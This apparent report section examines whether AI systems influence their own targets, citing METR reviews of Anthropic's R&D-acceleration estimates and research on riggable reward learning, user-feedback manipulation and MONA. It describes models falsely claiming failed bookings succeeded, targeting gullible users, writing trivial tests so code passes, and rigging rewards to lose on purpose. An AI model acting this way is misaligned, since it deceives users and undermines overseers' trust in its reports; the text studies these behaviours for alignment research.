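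A second review directly addressed the rewritten threshold. The August report stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

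METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR thinks it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold", apparently the one for automated research, which Anthropic had narrowed a week earlier. If METR applied the new wording, the July revision did not put the models clearly below the threshold, which counts against the suspicion that Anthropic designed it to do so. In that case, a difference of a few hundredths in an uncertain estimate might also determine whether the commitments to delay apply.

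Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that cuts had been made. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about them. The policy requires a full outside review only when Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report omits important evidence, or when the trust asks for one.

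## A formal test of whether the system influences its own target

An overseer can give good reasons for changing a standard whether or not the system's behaviour caused the change. Theorists have approached this in two ways. One is to treat the written specification as evidence of intent, which explains why correcting it can be rational. The other is to compare the target the overseer ends up with to the one she would have had if the system had acted differently. In both approaches, the target is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to every possible course of events. Neither approach uses the term "retroactive ratification".

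### A written reward as evidence

Designers write rewards with particular settings in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward to match but doesn't think of lava, so a robot that follows the reward literally may drive into lava.

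Their robot instead treats what Alice wrote as a clue to what she wants, and weighs each guess about her intent as follows:

P(*w* | *v*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(*β* *w*·*φ*) / *Z*(*w*)

- *v* is the reward Alice wrote, a list of weights for features such as grass and dirt. *w* is one guess at the weights she really wants.
- P(*w*) is the probability of that guess before reading *v*, and P(*w* | *v*) is its probability afterwards. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".
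- *φ* lists how much of each feature the robot would meet, on average, if it followed *v* in the settings Alice had in mind.
- *w*·*φ* multiplies each weight by the matching amount and adds up the results. It measures how well *v* works in those settings if *w* is what she wants.
- *β* measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. At zero, what she wrote is no evidence at all.
- *Z*(*w*) is the total of exp(*β* *w*·*φ*) over all the rewards she could have written. Dividing by it stops a guess from gaining probability just because it rates every outcome highly.

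Alice's settings contain no lava, so the lava entry in *φ* is zero whatever reward she writes. The weight on lava therefore drops out, and her reward doesn't change the probabilities about lava. The robot plans for the worst plausible weights, so it goes around the lava. In simulations, it entered lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally, though both did worse when they relied on software that sometimes misclassified lava as the target. The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer.

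By this reasoning, a specification is weak evidence about cases its authors never considered, and changing it when such a case turns up doesn't necessarily go against their intent. The airline benchmark's treatment of upgrades may be such a case. But the formula assumes that the right *w* exists before the robot acts and doesn't change because of what it does. That assumption holds in the lava example, since driving through lava doesn't make Alice want the robot to do it, but it can fail with a manager, who may come to want an unexpected report because she has read it.

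### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse systems that pursue a target while still learning what it is. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability P(*R* | *h*) to each reward function *R*, given the complete history *h* of what the system did and observed. This definition covers a manager who settles on her goal after reading the system's work.

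A process is unriggable if the system can't change the expected result by acting differently. Let π be the system's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let *e*(*h*) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history *h*. The process is unriggable if

Σ P(*h* | π) *e*(*h*), added up over all histories,

is the same for every policy π, and remains so from any later point in the interaction. Otherwise it is riggable.

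A process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts outside the system's reach. Let μ stand for a possible environment, which determines how the world would respond to each action. Then, for some fixed P(*R* | μ),

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) P(μ | *h*), added up over all environments.

The history still matters, but only as evidence about which environment the system is in.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate both definitions with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which parent the child asks and what that parent answers.

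| What the parents would answer | What asking does | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely | Reveals their shared answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each "banker" or "doctor" with equal chance, independently | May settle the career, but the child can't tell which way | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", as the child knows | Lets the child pick the career | Riggable |

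Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because nobody can choose in advance what honest evidence will show on average, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The two reward functions remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the program will swap the rewards and lose on purpose, because losing is much easier than winning.

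Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward and the same best behaviour. This offers limited reassurance, because the counterpart of the chess process would still reward losing on purpose.

Riggable processes can fail more badly, by leading to a choice that is certain to be worse than another by every standard under consideration. Suppose becoming a banker is worth 10 points and becoming a doctor 1. The child in the third row asks the mother, even if asking her loses a point under either reward, because 9 is more than 1. Yet asking the father would have scored a point more by both the banker standard and the doctor standard. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to such a choice, while any riggable one can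 be made to do so by relabelling its rewards.

They also trained simulated agents on a small grid with the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent with the riggable learning process learned not to ask. Its target therefore stayed split equally between the two careers, and it took the money and scored a nominal 4.9 points. Judged by the doctor target alone, it scored −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have scored 0.9. An AI system that scores well under a vague specification could similarly gain by not asking what the overseer meant.

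### When substitution pays

The same reasoning applies to a simple case of retroactive ratification, with invented numbers. A manager asks an AI system to find out why sales fell in March, and the system has a 50% chance of succeeding. It can always produce a chart of where sales fell, which is easier but isn't what she requested. If it delivers the chart, she has a 60% chance of deciding that this was what she needed. In the end, only one of the two results, the explanation or the chart, counts as success, and the system scores 1 if it delivered that result and 0 otherwise.

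| How the manager sets the target | Average score for seeking the cause | Average score for delivering the chart |
|---|---|---|
| She may adopt the chart after seeing it | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Independently of the output, with a 90% chance that it is the cause | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |

In the first row, a system that maximises its score delivers the chart. In general, if *p* is the chance of succeeding at the request and *q* is the chance of ratification, substitution has the higher expected score whenever *q* is greater than *p*. Harder requests lower *p*, so substitution can score higher even with a less willing overseer. For example, if the system would find the cause only one time in ten, delivering the chart is the better choice when the manager would adopt it one time in five.

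The first process is riggable because the target is certain to be the cause if the system looks for the cause, but has a 60% chance of becoming the chart if the system delivers the chart. In the second row, the target has a 90% chance of being the cause and a 10% chance of being the chart, whatever the system does. A system may still have reason to do unrequested work when the target is independent of its actions. If there were a 40% chance that the manager wanted the chart, delivering it would average 0.4, against 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for seeking the cause, so delivering the chart would be a sensible guess about her intent.

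The example also assumes that the system has to choose between looking for the cause and using the chart. If it could look for the cause first and fall back on the chart, it would average 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so it would do better to look first. A deadline or the resources needed to look could rule that out.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest a way to make any target independent of the system's actions. If designers tell a system to pursue the goal that someone sealed in an envelope an hour ago, it can't affect that goal, but if they tell it to pursue whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the goal itself. They can avoid this problem by specifying the goal that people would have written if nobody had switched the system on. The system can still put its own note in the envelope, but the note is no evidence of what people would have written with the system off. This is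 a stricter version of asking whether the overseer would have accepted a result beforehand.

The test is hard to carry out, because someone has to work out what would have happened otherwise. People can modify evolving rubrics while the system runs, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process open to such changes is almost certainly riggable.

### Selection without a plan

A system can learn to substitute without representing what the manager thinks or intending to change it. If training includes a thousand attempts of each kind, looking for the cause earns about 500 points and delivering the chart earns about 600, so training makes charts more common.

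*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that even a very simple learner can influence its own target. The learner consisted of two numbers, each a prediction of a random quantity, and the best prediction for both was zero. But if the second number was above 0.5, the first quantity became easier to predict on the next round. Ordinary training still settled on the right predictions. The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. This could select learners whose wrong predictions made their later task easier, even though the learners couldn't plan. A developer who compares several versions of a model and keeps the one whose work overseers liked best applies a similar kind of selection.

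Language models can learn such behaviour from users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small model that had already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a user wanted to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Admitting the failure tended to earn a bad rating, so the model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. Talking the user out of the trip resembles the substitution example, because it replaces a goal the model can't achieve with one it can.

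The model found these tactics through random variation in its own answers, within a few rounds of training. In a separate task modelled on therapy, it learned to target gullible users even when they made up only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with the rest. An overseer who is hard to sway may therefore see no sign of a problem. The experiment doesn't show how common gullible users are, because the researchers wrote the gullibility into the simulated users.

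In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) gave a model more direct control over its target by having it write tests for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. Training rewarded the tests for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. Its score rose, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back.

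Their remedy trains each step only on that step's reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. A model that writes an easy test then gets no reward for that step when its later code passes. The forecast must not depend on the outcome, because the researchers found that the problem can return if it does. An overseer who decides what she wanted only after seeing the finished product gives approval that depends on the outcome. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes other designs that give a system no reason to tamper with its reward function or with the information that function uses.

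A system trained on approval in advance may never learn good strategies that people don't understand. For example, an overseer who had to approve moves by forecasting their results would probably have rejected AlphaGo's move 37. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

### Which version of the overseer decides

If the system can change what a person wants, someone has to decide which of her preferences should count. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person as having a different reward function in each state of mind. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob normally values being left alone at 10 and being shown a theory at −100. After seeing one, he becomes a believer and values being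 shown another at 100 and being left alone at −100.

Leaving Bob alone earns 30 points over three steps. If each step is scored by his view at the time, showing him theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system converts him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, four of which are below.

| Whose view counts | What the system does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him, given at least three steps | Later approval outweighs his first objection |
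| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even in a single step | His original view counts for nothing |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a believer if he starts as one | He can't change his mind |
| Every view he could come to hold | Leaves him alone | It often permits nothing except inaction |

None of the eight standards avoids both bad influence and excessive caution. The examples are tiny, and they show that each standard can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human preferences resembles the standard in the second row. People compare answers after reading them, when any flattery or false confidence has already had its effect. The manager who may adopt the chart applies the same standard, since only her final view determines the score.

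### Legitimate changes of mind

The main objection is that goals can change for good reasons, as March argued, so a ban on all influence would also forbid learning. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when they had no strong preference before. The way a researcher asks about a preference can also change the answer, so even asking the manager what she wants may influence her preference. Some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, are meant to influence their users.

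Loyalty to old goals can also do harm. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose values adapt to a changing society while an AI assistant pulls them towards its picture of what they used to value. Suppose society changes at a steady speed *v*, people adapt at rate *k*, the assistant pulls with strength *α* and it updates its picture at rate *λ*. If we leave out chance and the influence of other people, their equations imply that a person's values lag behind by

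(*v* / *k*) × (1 + *α* / *λ*).

An assistant that pulls as strongly as it updates (*α* = *λ*) therefore doubles the lag. This result follows from the model's assumptions and is not a finding about real users. A dissident would dispute the model's assumption that values should follow society.

The objection defeats a ban on influence, but it does not show that the system should be rewarded for its influence. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing a reward for changing people's preferences is different from rewarding a system for keeping them the same. The manager can adopt charts as her goal from April onwards and still score the March work on whether it found the cause. The March chart then adds nothing to the score, but she has still learned from it. This would not be enough if training added up scores over many months, because delivering a chart in March could make it easier to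 score well in April. The system also gets no credit for useful surprises, so it may stop producing them.

Sometimes a person seems to change her goal when she is only learning how to get what she already wants, and these cases are easier to handle. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies how an observer could infer the fixed goal of someone who is still learning to pursue it. It proves that some methods work under certain assumptions about how she learns, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

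Kanwal and Tran would let a system influence a person to improve her well-being, but only within set bounds. These include limits on how far the system brings her short-term wants into conflict with her deeper values, and on how much she would regret the outcome when she looks back. But she looks back with the preferences she has at the end, so a system that had thoroughly changed them would stay within the regret limit. Preventing this would depend mostly on separate limits on manipulation, and people would have to decide how strict to make them.

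### What remains a matter of judgement

Carroll and colleagues show that the numbers alone can't determine which influence is acceptable. They replace Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and the conspiracy theories with an AI trainer's nudges to exercise. Diana dislikes the first nudge as much as Bob dislikes the first theory, and once she is energetic, she values the next nudge as much as Bob values the next theory once he is a believer. The two cases are mathematically identical, so no rule that uses only the numbers can treat them differently, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and not of converting Bob.

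Someone also has to decide which facts define the target. In Armstrong and colleagues' grid experiments, the mother's answer is correct because the researchers made asking her the default. If they had chosen the father, the same method would have made his answer correct. In an organisation, it may be unclear whether the relevant intent belongs to the manager, the staff who use her reports or the customers. It is also sometimes impossible to say what people would have wanted without the system, especially once they have worked with it for years.

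The probabilities are also unknown in practice. If the manager adopted 60% of the unrequested charts she received, she can use that figure as an estimate of *q*, but she can't tell from it how many she would have wanted anyway. To find out, she could approve or reject some of the proposed substitutions from a description, before the system has produced anything, and compare her approval rate with the 60%.
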